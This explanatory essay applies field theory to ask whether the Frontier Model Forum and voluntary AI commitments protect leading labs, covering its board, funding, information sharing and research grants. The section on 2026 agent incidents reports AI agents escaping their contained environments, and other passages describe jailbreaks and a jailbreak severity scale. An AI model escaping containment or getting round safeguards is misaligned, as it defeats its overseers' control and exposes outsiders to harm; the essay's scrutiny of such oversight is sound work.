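# Do AI industry governance bodies protect the leading labs? The Frontier Model Forum, voluntary commitments and field theory

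## What does field theory say about bodies an industry sets up to govern itself?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023 to promote the safe development of frontier models. These are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Five days earlier, the same four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had made voluntary commitments at the White House. These were public promises, not required by law, on matters such as testing and security. More companies signed pledges at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI followed in 2026.

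Many industries set up bodies to govern themselves, and some sociologists expect these bodies usually to protect the industry's dominant members. Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam set out the reasoning in an article, *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011), and at greater length in a book, *A Theory of Fields* (2012). Fligstein had been studying large corporations and McAdam the civil rights movement. As colleagues at the University of Arizona in the late 1980s, they decided that they were both studying how people build a stable social order and how other people upset it.

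### Fields, incumbents and challengers

Their basic unit is the strategic action field, or field for short, a social arena whose members take account of one another and share an understanding of its purpose, positions and rules. Members can agree on who has power and what the rules allow but still think the arrangement is unfair.

The boundary of a field depends on the issue. Fligstein and McAdam point out that the about 2,500 four-year colleges in the United States do not ordinarily form one field, because each college watches and competes with a much smaller set that it regards as its peers. But if Congress threatened to change the tax status of all of them, they would become a single field for as long as the fight lasted.

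Within a field, the incumbents are the members with disproportionate influence, and the rules tend to reflect their interests. In higher education, for example, the incumbents are old, rich research universities. If everyone accepts that a proper university has a campus, a large library and professors who publish, these universities already meet the standard. The challengers have little influence but can state a different vision of the field. A new online college might hold that a degree should certify tested skills and that a campus is unnecessary. Most of the time, it will keep fairly quiet about this and conform. Fligstein and McAdam compare the challengers' position to a prisoner's dilemma. A successful revolt would benefit the challengers, but a failed one could provoke the incumbents to retaliate, so the challengers wait for signs of weakness.

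A settlement is the working agreement that holds a field together, covering both the rules and who has power. Some settlements are imposed by one dominant group, others come from a coalition, and most mix the two. Fligstein and McAdam expect members to constantly contest the settlement in small ways, even in the calmest fields. They expect large changes mainly after outside shocks, such as a war, a depression or a new law.

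### What governance units do, and for whom

The last concept is the internal governance unit (governance unit for short), an organisation inside a field whose job is to keep the field orderly. Examples include university accrediting bodies, trade associations, the commissioner's office of a sports league and the ethics committee of a bar association. State agencies do not count because they are outside the field.

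In the book, Fligstein and McAdam list five internal functions and one external function that such a unit may perform. A unit need not perform them all.

| Function | What the unit does | An accrediting body's version |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | Provides routine services to members | Organises reviews and trains reviewers |
| Information | Gathers information for members and sometimes for outsiders | Publishes lists of accredited colleges |
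| Regulation | Monitors members' conduct and presses them to follow the rules | Sends inspectors to campuses |
| Enforcement | Catches and punishes members who break the rules | Puts a college on probation |
| Certification | Controls who may belong to the field | Grants or withdraws accredited status |
| External relations | Lobbies the state and speaks for the field in public | Deals with Congress and the education department |

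Dealing with outsiders is often most of a governance body's work. According to field theory, heads of national trade associations typically spend far more time on legislators and the heads of foreign associations than on their own members.

Governance units usually appear when a field is forming or when a crisis threatens some of its members. Challengers may help to create them, since they want stability too. Even a unit that does little lends the field legitimacy, in the book's words, "through the appearance of order, rationality, and equity".

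In the article, "nearly all" governance units bear the imprint of the field's most powerful incumbents; in the book, "virtually all" do. Both versions add that the units are "generally" there to guard the incumbents' interests, not to act as neutral arbiters, whatever their founders said in public. This second claim, about which side a body takes when incumbents and challengers want different things, is much stronger than the first. A body can carry the incumbents' imprint in its staff, budget and vocabulary and still occasionally make one of them do something it doesn't want to do.

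Why expect it to take the incumbents' side? Nobody has to act in bad faith. The main reason is that the incumbents had the largest hand in writing the rules, so a unit that enforces those rules with perfect fairness still preserves the incumbents' advantage. An accreditor that counts library books honestly is doing the old universities a favour. The book adds three more specific services:

- The unit takes over the work of running the field, which the incumbents had to do themselves while it was forming.
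- It makes the field's rules look natural, partly by producing the standard information on which everyone, challengers included, then relies.
- It builds friendships in government that the incumbents can call on in a crisis.

Choosing who runs a governance body also helps its most powerful members control it. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, for example, officially exist for the good of all countries, but by informal custom an American heads the first and a European the second. In field theory's account, the richest countries largely control both.

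They allow one exception. Sometimes the state imposes a governance unit on a field, typically to curb one or more incumbents and make competition more even. Such a unit acts as a neutral arbiter, "at least initially", but they do not say how long its neutrality tends to last or what ends it.

### Frontier AI as a field

The terms carry over to frontier AI fairly easily. The incumbents are the leading AI companies, which build the most capable models and know before anyone else what those models can do. The Frontier Model Forum appears to be a governance unit, since it is a trade body that leading companies founded while the field was still taking shape. The White House commitments are a text, not an organisation, so they fit better as a draft of part of a settlement, a first attempt to write down what a responsible company does.

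The voluntary commitments also do not fit neatly under the exception for units that the state imposes. The White House convened the companies and published their promises, but it could not compel them. In their book, Fligstein and McAdam describe a range of ways a state can help a field form, from actively sponsoring particular groups to passively approving a deal that private parties have already struck. The commitments seem to fall somewhere in the middle. Any such approval confirms certain members as the ones who count, and an invitation to the White House surely does so to some degree.

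Critics of the incumbent companies say they would like roughly the following settlement. Development continues at a pace the companies choose. Each company publishes a frontier AI framework, a policy that names dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. The company sets those thresholds itself and judges when a model has crossed one. This is a hypothesis about what the companies want, and they differ among themselves, but it identifies the rules that could be entrenched. Entrenchment means any effect that makes the incumbents' position, or the rules they prefer, harder to change.

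The challengers are harder to place because they fall into two groups that want different things. Safety advocates are the researchers, civil-society groups and company staff who want stricter limits on frontier AI than the companies would choose. In their rival vision, outsiders set the thresholds and someone has the power to halt a project. The second group is the smaller developers, including those who release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Many of them worry instead about rules so heavy that only the largest companies can afford to follow them.

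A rule that every developer must pay for outside testing before releasing a powerful model would help some challengers and hurt others. Safety advocates would see it as a gain. A large company could spread the cost over its revenue, but a small one might have to give up. Open-weight developers would have a further problem, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Whether the Forum favours incumbents over challengers therefore depends on which challengers are meant.

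In *The Field of Theory*, a reply to Stephan Fuchs's hostile review of their book, Fligstein and McAdam write that actors "can be crudely divided" into incumbents and challengers. In *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2012), the main published criticism of the article, Jack Goldstone and Bert Useem object that much social conflict sets elites against other elites, or challengers against other challengers, and that a theory with two sides cannot adequately describe it. Their objection seems to fit frontier AI well.

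Fligstein and McAdam think of fields as nested, so that a company is both a member of a field and a field in its own right. A safety team can therefore belong to an incumbent in the industry and be a challenger within its own company, where it competes with product teams for staff, computing power and time. A public promise might matter more within the company than in the industry, because the safety team can cite it when competing for these resources.

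Frontier AI is also a young field, and the theorists acknowledge that outcomes are hardest to predict before a field has settled. They estimate that the American car industry took about thirty years to become a stable field, and organised medicine about fifteen. Until then the rules are not yet fixed, and a coalition of relatively poor groups can sometimes beat richer ones.

### How well does the claim stand up?

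"Nearly all" and "generally" express the judgement of two experienced scholars, supported by examples, rather than measured frequencies. The article contains no count or sample of governance units, and the claim is not among its sixteen numbered propositions. The judgement may well be right, but a reader who knew only that the Forum was a governance unit could not infer from it, say, a 95 per cent chance that the Forum protects the leading labs.

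Part of the claim also looks true by definition. Field theory defines incumbents as the members whose interests the rules reflect, and governance units as the organisations that keep the rules working. Governance units therefore help incumbents, in the limited sense that any stability helps whoever is currently dominant. *Organizations and strategic action fields*, a 2013 commentary on the blog Understanding Society, reads governance units as the theory's explanation of why organisations stay so stable when everyone in them is manoeuvring. If that is their role in the theory, their conservatism is not a discovery. To add anything to the definitions, the claim has to be that a governance unit leaves the incumbents better off, or the challengers worse off, than they would have been without it.

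A more serious worry is that the theory can explain almost any result. It fits if the Forum ignores safety advocates, but also if the companies give them some of what they ask for, because Fligstein and McAdam list concessions to challengers, even admission to the ruling coalition, among the ways incumbents restore order without transforming the field. If a body turns out to be neutral, perhaps the state imposed it, and if it later drifts towards the incumbents, the qualifier "at least initially" allows for that. Each explanation is reasonable on its own, but together they leave very little that could count against the claim, unless somebody specifies beforehand what would.

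Goldstone and Useem make a similar complaint about the article as a whole. They say its propositions are too vague to test, citing phrases such as "actions of the state" and "more connected". Fligstein and McAdam had ended by inviting an empirical "test" of their perspective, and Goldstone and Useem want an actual test. They suggest naming in advance the observable events and relationships that the theory requires, then checking for them. They had done this for prison riots, and found that riots broke out where wardens, staff and state officials were at odds with one another, not simply where prisoners had organised.

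They also dispute the claim about governance units. They write that it may hold for traditional and authoritarian fields but should not hold for fields designed to be democratic, where the governing body is meant to protect average and weaker members from the strong. They grant that privileged groups form even in these fields and try to take control, which leads to a continuing struggle over the governing body with no fixed winner.

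Goldstone and Useem's point probably doesn't help the Forum's defenders much. The members of a trade association are companies, and neither the public nor safety advocates vote in it, so it is not a democratic field in their sense. Their point would apply better to a body that answered to a legislature or gave outsiders real votes. They also disagree with Fligstein and McAdam less than it seems. Fligstein and McAdam's book says that battles for control of governance units are "almost always" a feature of major conflicts in a field, and people do not usually fight over something that can only serve one side.

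Another criticism, which seems more damaging, concerns the article's claim that new visions of a field come from challengers or invaders, while incumbents defend what exists. Goldstone and Useem call this "plainly false", because elites often see a threat or an opening first and start the change themselves. Gorbachev, for example, began perestroika well before any challenger had much effect on the Soviet Union. The Forum and the White House commitments were also reforms from above, whatever pressure lay behind them. Goldstone and Useem, following Tocqueville, add that rulers can lose control of such reforms. Once they have admitted that the old rules are inadequate, and have shown weakness by doing so, challengers have a new opening. A pledge that incumbents designed for their own purposes could therefore end up giving safety advocates leverage, meaning an ability to make a company do something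 it would not otherwise have done.

Fligstein and McAdam give a similar example from their own department at Arizona. Some years before they arrived, a coalition of professors had drafted a constitution to restrain an autocratic department head. It had no legal standing, and the university still gave the head full control. Yet members brought the document to every meeting, argued from its text and appointed a parliamentarian to interpret it, while the deposed head ended up on the margins. Fligstein and McAdam call the example rather trivial, and a sociology department is far smaller than a trillion-dollar industry. Its members also met face to face and had their standing with one another at stake. Still, the example shows that challengers can write a rule with no legal force and use it to restrain an incumbent.

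*A Theory of Fields* rejects the idea that the powerful always win. In a passage quoted in a *Sociological Research Online* review, the book lists some familiar conclusions of sociology, including "Capitalists always win", and calls that outlook partial at best and at worst highly misleading.

They also allow for fields whose members are roughly equal, and expect coalitions where no one can dominate. In the book they imagine a city with several charities that feed the poor. If one is much larger, it captures the big donors and the city's support, and the rest struggle. If all are small, they may set up a council and divide the city between them. The Forum's founders look more like the second case, since they were rivals and none could simply give orders to the others. But we can infer little from this about how they treat anyone else. The article's description of a dominant coalition facing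 a less organised opposition fits better, because companies can share power evenly inside a body that dominates the field.

### Six questions that evidence can answer

The claim can be tested only if it rests on facts that one can look up, along the lines Goldstone and Useem proposed. Six questions seem to cover most of what needs checking for the AI bodies and pledges.

1. **Who holds the votes and the money?** This tests the weaker statement, about imprint. If the leading companies choose the board and pay the budget, the imprint is there. Seats for outsiders would count against it only if those outsiders could block a decision. Money matters because, as Goldstone and Useem stress, a governance unit needs a constant supply of funds and staff, and whoever provides them can stop.

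2. **Can the body punish a member?** Of the five internal functions, enforcement and certification are the ones with teeth. A body that only provides services and information may be useful, but it also lends its members legitimacy at little cost to them. Formal powers are not everything, however. Goldstone and Useem borrow an observation from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, that educational accreditors have little power to regulate or tax and depend on volunteers from one institution to inspect another. It works where the members believe in the standards, and would not work where they did not.

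3. **Does members' conduct change?** The comparison has to be with what the companies would have done anyway. A promise to carry on with an existing practice changes nothing, even if the company keeps it to the letter. Evidence of a change would be a delayed release, a test that the company had not planned to run, or money moved to safety work from something else.

4. **Is law delayed?** Companies head off law when they act voluntarily so that binding rules come later, come weaker or do not come. It would be too quick to treat the opposite outcome, a pledge that becomes law, as a defeat for them. Fligstein, in *The Theory of Fields and Its Application to Corporate Governance* (2016), notes that dominant groups also keep their power when the state codifies their existing practices. So it matters whether the law demands more than the companies were already doing.

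5. **Do outsiders gain influence?** This is where the Arizona constitution comes in. The thing to look for is a case in which safety advocates held a company to its own words and the company gave way at some cost to itself. Invitations to meetings are weak evidence, because a company can consult people and then ignore them.

6. **Who is shut out?** Certification controls entry to a field, and a costly standard can do the same without anyone intending it. The people to ask about here are the smaller and open-weight developers. Their answer may well differ from the advocates' answer to the fifth question, since a rule that advocates fought for can also be one that a small company cannot afford.

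## Who controls the Frontier Model Forum, and what does it do?

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI control the Frontier Model Forum. They are its only members, their fees fund it, and each has one employee on its board. Field theory's weaker claim, that governance units are shaped by the field's most powerful incumbents, is clearly true here. The stronger claim, that such a body sides with incumbents when challengers want something different, is harder to settle. The evidence must come from what the Forum has produced, what it has stayed out of and what it has asked governments to do.

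### Founders, votes and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), gave it four aims: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with policymakers, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum's current mission statement, *Our mission*, includes only the first three. The Forum now concentrates on severe risks to public safety, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Most of these risks come from outsiders misusing a model rather than from the conduct of the company that built it.

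Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Membership seems unchanged since then. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six companies in his June 2026 testimony to a US House subcommittee, which the Forum published as *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026).

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation under US tax law, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce. Charities may do only limited lobbying, but 501(c)(6) organisations may lobby without limit, so the Forum's policy against lobbying is voluntary.

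The Frontier Model Forum has a small budget. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Between 55 and 61 per cent of spending in those years went to programmes, and most of the rest went to administration. If the six companies paid equal shares in 2025, each paid about $500,000, which is probably less than some of them pay one senior researcher. Members promise at least three years of financial support, so no single company could suddenly cut off the Forum's funding, but the six together could close it whenever they chose.

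The board, as the annual report lists it, has one person from each member.

| Company | Board member | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nicole Foster | Director of Amazon Web Services Global AI/ML |
| Anthropic | Michael Sellitto | Head of Global Affairs |
| Google | Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs, Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Polina Zvyagina | Director, AI Policy and Governance |
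| Microsoft | Natasha Crampton | Vice President and Chief Responsible AI Officer |
| OpenAI | Sasha Baker | Head of National Security Policy |

At least four of the six board members hold policy or public-affairs posts, and none has a title that suggests they run a safety research team. One innocent reason is that rival companies need people who can negotiate and make commitments on their behalf. Still, most of the members deal with governments for a living, and none of them answers to the public or to safety advocates.

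The founders had promised outsiders some voice. They wrote in July 2023 that the Forum would establish an advisory board "over the coming months", with a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives, to help guide its strategy and priorities. The Forum repeated the promise on an early page of its website, but it appears never to have set up the board. The annual report lists no advisory board, the Forum's current account of its governance covers only the executive director and the operating board, and its list of announcements since 2023 includes no appointment of advisers.

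According to the Forum's annual report, biosafety experts from inside and outside the companies met regularly in working groups to discuss threats, tests and safeguards, and their discussions contributed to three published briefs. The outside experts can improve a paper on biological risk, but they have no formal say in what the Forum works on. An advisory board could not have outvoted the companies either, but its members could have objected publicly when the Forum ignored a subject, or resigned, which would have been awkward for a body that relies on its credibility.

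### Who can join?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* gives the most detailed account of the three criteria a company must meet to join. It must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, it must have a track record of safety, and it must commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years.

To meet the safety criterion, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it supports outside evaluations and independent research. It also needs a review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a model's deployment. The word "may" means that a company qualifies with a process that could stop a release, even if the process has never stopped one.

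The capability criterion depends on the definition of a frontier model. In 2023 the founders defined it as a model that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excludes every existing model, because none can exceed the most advanced of them. The current, more workable definition is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, judged by either a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

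The scores that Meserole gave Congress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, show how this works. The best models scored about 60 per cent at the start of 2025 and about 80 per cent at the start of 2026. Suppose three developers applied at the start of 2026, and suppose for simplicity that this one test stood in for the whole range:

- A developer whose model scored 80 per cent would qualify easily.
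- A developer whose model scored 70 per cent would also qualify. It would be well behind the leaders, but it would beat everything that had been out for a year.
- A developer whose model scored 55 per cent would not qualify, since a year-old model already did better.

If the second developer applied with the same model at the start of 2027, it would fail, because the models that scored 80 per cent would by then have been out for a year. In effect, a company has to stay within about a year of the leaders. The Forum says it chose a definition broader than the current state of the art to bring in more companies that could contribute.

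So the definition isn't especially exclusive. Companies that release open-weight models can also join, as Meta was releasing them when it became a member. The other two criteria leave more to judgement. Representatives of the existing members oversee the Forum, so a newcomer presumably needs their approval.

### What the members tell one another

Sharing information about dangers was part of the Forum's purpose from the start, and it took nearly two years to arrange. Competition law makes companies nervous about exchanging information with rivals, so the Forum spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what they could share and what legal protection they needed. On 28 March 2025 it announced that all six had signed a voluntary agreement. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains, this covers three categories:

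- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards. They include jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, along with information about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

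The agreement applied only to member companies. The Forum had helped pass on warnings even before the agreement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for instance, the Forum made sure that researchers at the other companies knew about them.

Little is publicly known about how much members have shared under the agreement. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as "unclear" in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, gave some details. It reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance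 and test data for requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The update did not give the number of warnings shared, an example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it, or any indication of how much each of the six members contributed.

The fullest account came in May 2026, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Its rules allow recipients to use shared information in nine ways, all for safety and security, including improving threat detection, designing safety tests and creating training data to close known safety gaps. Without such limits, a company might hesitate to describe a capability that puts it ahead of its rivals, in case they learned how to copy it. The Forum also reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but again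 gave no examples.

Much of the brief distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is continuous, mostly voluntary and runs in several directions. Reporting is usually a legal duty to notify an authority after a particular event. The Forum recommends that governments define reportable incidents narrowly, with concrete thresholds, and that near misses and other early warnings go through voluntary channels instead. It also advises against sharing schemes in which taking part triggers a duty to report, because companies would then share less.

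This is a good argument, because a regulator who receives ten thousand trivial reports may miss the serious one, and an engineer who expects a legal inquiry will be careful about what goes in an email. But the arrangement also has a drawback that the Forum says little about. Near misses are often the best evidence that a company's precautions are weak. If companies tell only one another about them, the regulator finds out after the harm, and safety advocates may never find out. The founders' 2023 statement called for channels "among companies, governments and relevant stakeholders". Almost three years later, the Forum was still only exploring how to share with governments, although it also planned to bring in other frontier developers.

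### Grants for safety research

The AI Safety Fund is the Forum's main contribution to research. The four founding companies set it up in late 2023 with their own money and donations from Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to the annual report, it is a $12 million fund. It has made two rounds of grants.

In the first round, 12 recipients shared $4 million to work on biosafety tests and on how to assess dangerous capabilities and detect deceptive behaviour by AI. In the second, in November 2025, 11 recipients shared more than $5.2 million for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents. Recipients got an average of about $330,000 in the first round and $470,000 in the second, enough to pay a small team for a year or two.

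The annual report highlights two results. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with images that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virology laboratory. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Nemesys Insights developed about 1,000 prompts, and tools for using them, to test whether models would help with bacterial weapons. Publication was waiting for a review of whether the material was too dangerous to release.

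The virology test is probably the clearest public good in the Forum's record. Other people can now run it to check a company's claim that its model is harmless in biology. In field theory terms, the incumbents helped pay for a tool that challengers can use against them, though the philanthropists also paid and might have funded it without the Forum.

Control of the fund has moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, originally managed it, which put some distance between the companies and the choice of grants. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. A trade association now hands out money meant partly for independent evaluation of its own members' products, which gives researchers who hope for another grant a reason to soften their criticism. Nobody seems to have planned the change to gain control, and the Forum's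 own second round included grants on subjects that matter to safety advocates. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects.

### From briefs to standards

Most of the Forum's public output is documents. By September 2026 it had published five technical reports on frontier AI frameworks and 18 shorter issue briefs. The first four reports came out between April and August 2025 and covered how to test a model for dangerous capabilities, how to set thresholds, what safeguards to apply and how outside parties might assess all this. The fifth, on cyber risks, followed in February 2026. In it, the Forum noted that every member had published a framework.

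Shared methods let people compare companies' measurements of biological risk, and make it harder for a company under commercial pressure to pick whichever method gives the most favorable result. In May 2025 the Forum published a brief on what it called an emerging industry consensus about a core biosafety threshold, the point at which a model might need further testing or stronger safeguards. Safety advocates can hold a company to a common threshold more easily than to a private one.

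The same documents also strengthen the settlement that critics say the companies want, in which each company sets and applies its own thresholds. The Forum's reports explain how to do this well and leave the company in charge. In a March 2025 brief on reporting the results of biological tests, members sorted the information into what the public could see, what only trusted experts could see and what should remain private. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed test result could help an attacker. But the companies drew up the categories, and they have an interest in keeping embarrassing results from the public. The report on third-party assessment likewise does not require members to let outsiders test a model before its release.

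These ideas may become part of a formal standard. In his testimony to Congress, Meserole said that the Forum contributes to standards work, and he mentioned a project at INCITS, an American committee on information technology standards, to write a standard for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. A formal standard would be harder to change than a brief on a website, so safety advocates would lose if it copied current practice and gain if it required more.

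A more recent example shows how quickly the industry can adopt one company's method. In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). Anthropic scored each jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gained, how many kinds of task it worked on, how much effort it took to use and how easily someone could find it. In November, the Forum released Version 1.0 of its own scale, with almost the same four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery (Frontier Model Forum, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*). Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the Forum's scale to CVSS, the system that security teams use to rate ordinary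 software flaws.

The scale is meant to help companies that receive many jailbreak reports decide which to fix first, and to help governments decide whether a reported jailbreak is cause for concern. The Forum plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, which is the right test of a scale. It also invited public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members".

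The design of a scale can still favour one side. Anthropic's draft measured the gain in capability against tools that attackers already had, so a jailbreak scores lower once other widely available models can do the same thing. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but the severity score can fall while the absolute danger stays the same or rises. An advocate who cared about the total danger might want a second score that measures it. Executives from five members, all but Meta, praised the framework in the Forum's announcement. The announcement gives no reason for Meta's absence, and it would be rash to infer a dispute from it.

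### Distillation, where safety and profit coincide

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher" model, which gives the student much of the teacher's ability at far lower cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes a problem when someone distills another company's model without permission.

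The Forum took up the subject in *Adversarial Distillation*, published on 23 February 2026. On safety, the Forum argues that the student model inherits abilities but not necessarily safeguards, so a copy of a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may be willing to help. If the copier releases the copy as an open-weight model, anyone can use it, and the original company can do nothing about it.

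Members also had a commercial reason to worry. A company that spends heavily on a model loses part of its advantage if a rival can acquire the same abilities by asking the model enough questions. Several members warned about this at about the same time. Meserole's testimony cites a Google report and an OpenAI letter to Congress, both dated 12 February 2026, and an Anthropic report published on the same day as the Forum's brief.

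How can one tell which motive shaped the Forum's position? One clue is how it separates acceptable from unacceptable distillation. Authorised distillation takes place within a company or under a permissive licence. Adversarial distillation, in the Forum's description, is often covert and often breaks the developer's terms of use. Consider two developers:

- One copies a member's model against its terms of use, then adds excellent safeguards of its own.
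- The other distils a model under a permissive licence and adds no safeguards at all.

If safety were the only concern, the second would be the greater worry. Under the Forum's distinction, though, the first is closer to an adversary and the second is authorised. The Forum also describes people who carry out adversarial distillation as malicious actors, so permission isn't its only criterion. But the distinction still depends largely on permission, and the Forum's members write the terms that grant or refuse it.

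The danger can still be real. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, found clear evidence that Chinese companies were trying to distil leading models into competing ones, some with possible military uses. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* argued that industry's defences were necessary but insufficient and that governments should step in. People with no share in the companies' profits can reach the same conclusion on security grounds.

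The subject does show how readily the Forum works when safety and profit favour the same action. On 6 April, within six weeks of the brief, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked copying and to report on it publicly. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, welcomed the plans in *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) as a way for fierce competitors to cooperate against industrial espionage.

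In June, Meserole told Congress that any effort to secure critical infrastructure "will be ineffective" without a parallel effort against adversarial distillation. That seems too strong, because a water company with better software defences is safer against every attacker, including those who use distilled models. Meserole recommended such defences in the same testimony. A challenger making this argument might have added that when a Forum member releases an open-weight model, it can also release powerful abilities that can't be recalled.

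### Can the Forum make anyone do anything?

Of the functions that field theory assigns to governance units, the Forum handles information and external relations well, and administration to some extent. It apparently does not inspect companies, order them to run tests or fine them for breaking promises. Its technical reports are advice. Its membership criteria include no procedure for expelling a company whose safety record gets worse, and its list of announcements includes no expulsion or public rebuke.

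The Forum's closest thing to a power is deciding which companies to admit. Members must have a track record of safety, so membership works as a mild form of certification that a company can cite when a customer or a senator asks whether it takes safety seriously. Unlike an accredited college, a member faces no inspections and no visible prospect of losing its status.

Some members seem to think that the industry needs a body with more authority. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 these three members were planning a separate organisation similar to FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. They would have little need for a new body if the Forum could already write and enforce rules for AI companies.

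### A trade association that does not lobby

On the day of the launch, Confino (2023) suggested in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* that the Forum might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum, however, states on its website that it "does not engage in lobbying", and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures.

The Forum nevertheless submitted five public comments to the US government between September 2024 and March 2026, all in response to requests for comment. Four went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology or the AI centre inside it, and covered managing misuse, chemical and biological models, a standard for testing AI, and the security of agents. The fifth concerned the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. US lobbying law generally exempts responses to such requests, as well as testimony to a congressional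 committee, so the Forum can submit these comments and still truthfully say that it does not lobby.

Parts of the testimony look like advocacy in the ordinary sense of the word. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the government might have to disclose what they tell it. He also urged policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels "rather than creating entirely new channels", arguing that this would be quicker than building new institutions. One of the existing channels he described was the Forum's own. The advice may be sound, since a new agency takes years to hire competent staff. Following it would also leave the companies in charge of an important flow of information about themselves.

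The no-lobbying policy still has some value. Because the Forum does not campaign for or against bills, an official can read its papers on biological testing without wondering which vote they are meant to influence. But its members don't need it to lobby, because they have their own policy staff, some of whom sit on the Forum's board. Each company can use the Forum's technical language in its own meetings with legislators.

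### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents several times got out of the closed software environments meant to contain them. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, counted three major incidents by early September. One happened during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and OpenAI had apparently known about another for many months before disclosing it. The Forum's published list of briefs, reports and news up to September includes no statement about any of these incidents, though an industry body for frontier safety might have been expected to respond.

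The Forum's closest contribution was general advice to developers. In June it published a brief on the security of agents, which Meserole summarised for Congress the next day. He explained that a model's behaviour is hard to predict, but that developers can contain the damage when something goes wrong by putting firm limits on the environment in which an agent runs and on the tools it can use. This advice is relevant, but it leaves open whether the organisations whose agents escaped had been following it.

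Members may have told one another more in private. The sharing agreement covers model autonomy, so a company could have used it to warn the others how its agents got out. That would be a real benefit, but outsiders could not know whether it had happened. The Forum has also kept itself apart from formal accountability. Its slides on *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), for a government workshop on 14 May, describe the Forum as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

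The Forum responded quite differently to distillation, where outsiders threatened its members' models. It published a brief within days of the first company reports, and its director took the matter to Congress. It said nothing in public about the events in which members' own systems caused trouble for outsiders. Two subjects are a small sample, and any trade association would find it difficult to comment on a member's failure, but this is the pattern one would expect from a body that looks after its members.

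### The case for a body without powers

The Forum cannot punish companies, and its defenders can argue that companies may tell it more as a result. The Forum makes this point in its May 2026 brief, warning that sharing erodes quickly if participants fear a regulatory penalty, legal liability or the loss of a competitive advantage.

An engineer at one company might discover a way around its model's safeguards and suspect that it also works on five rivals' models. Reporting it to a regulator might start an investigation of the engineer's own employer, and calling a rival directly would alarm the lawyers on both sides. If the companies already have an agreement to share such information, the engineer can send the details to a counterpart at each rival, and all six companies can start working on a fix that afternoon. This makes the public safer without anyone having to enforce a rule.

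A similar argument applies to shared methods. If a high score on the jailbreak scale led to a fine, companies would have a reason to dispute every score, and the results might come to depend on the skill of their lawyers. As long as the scale carries no penalty, companies can test it honestly and admit where it fails. A small staff with a few million dollars can do this work well, and an inspectorate probably could not have persuaded six competitors to hand over their collections of jailbreaks.

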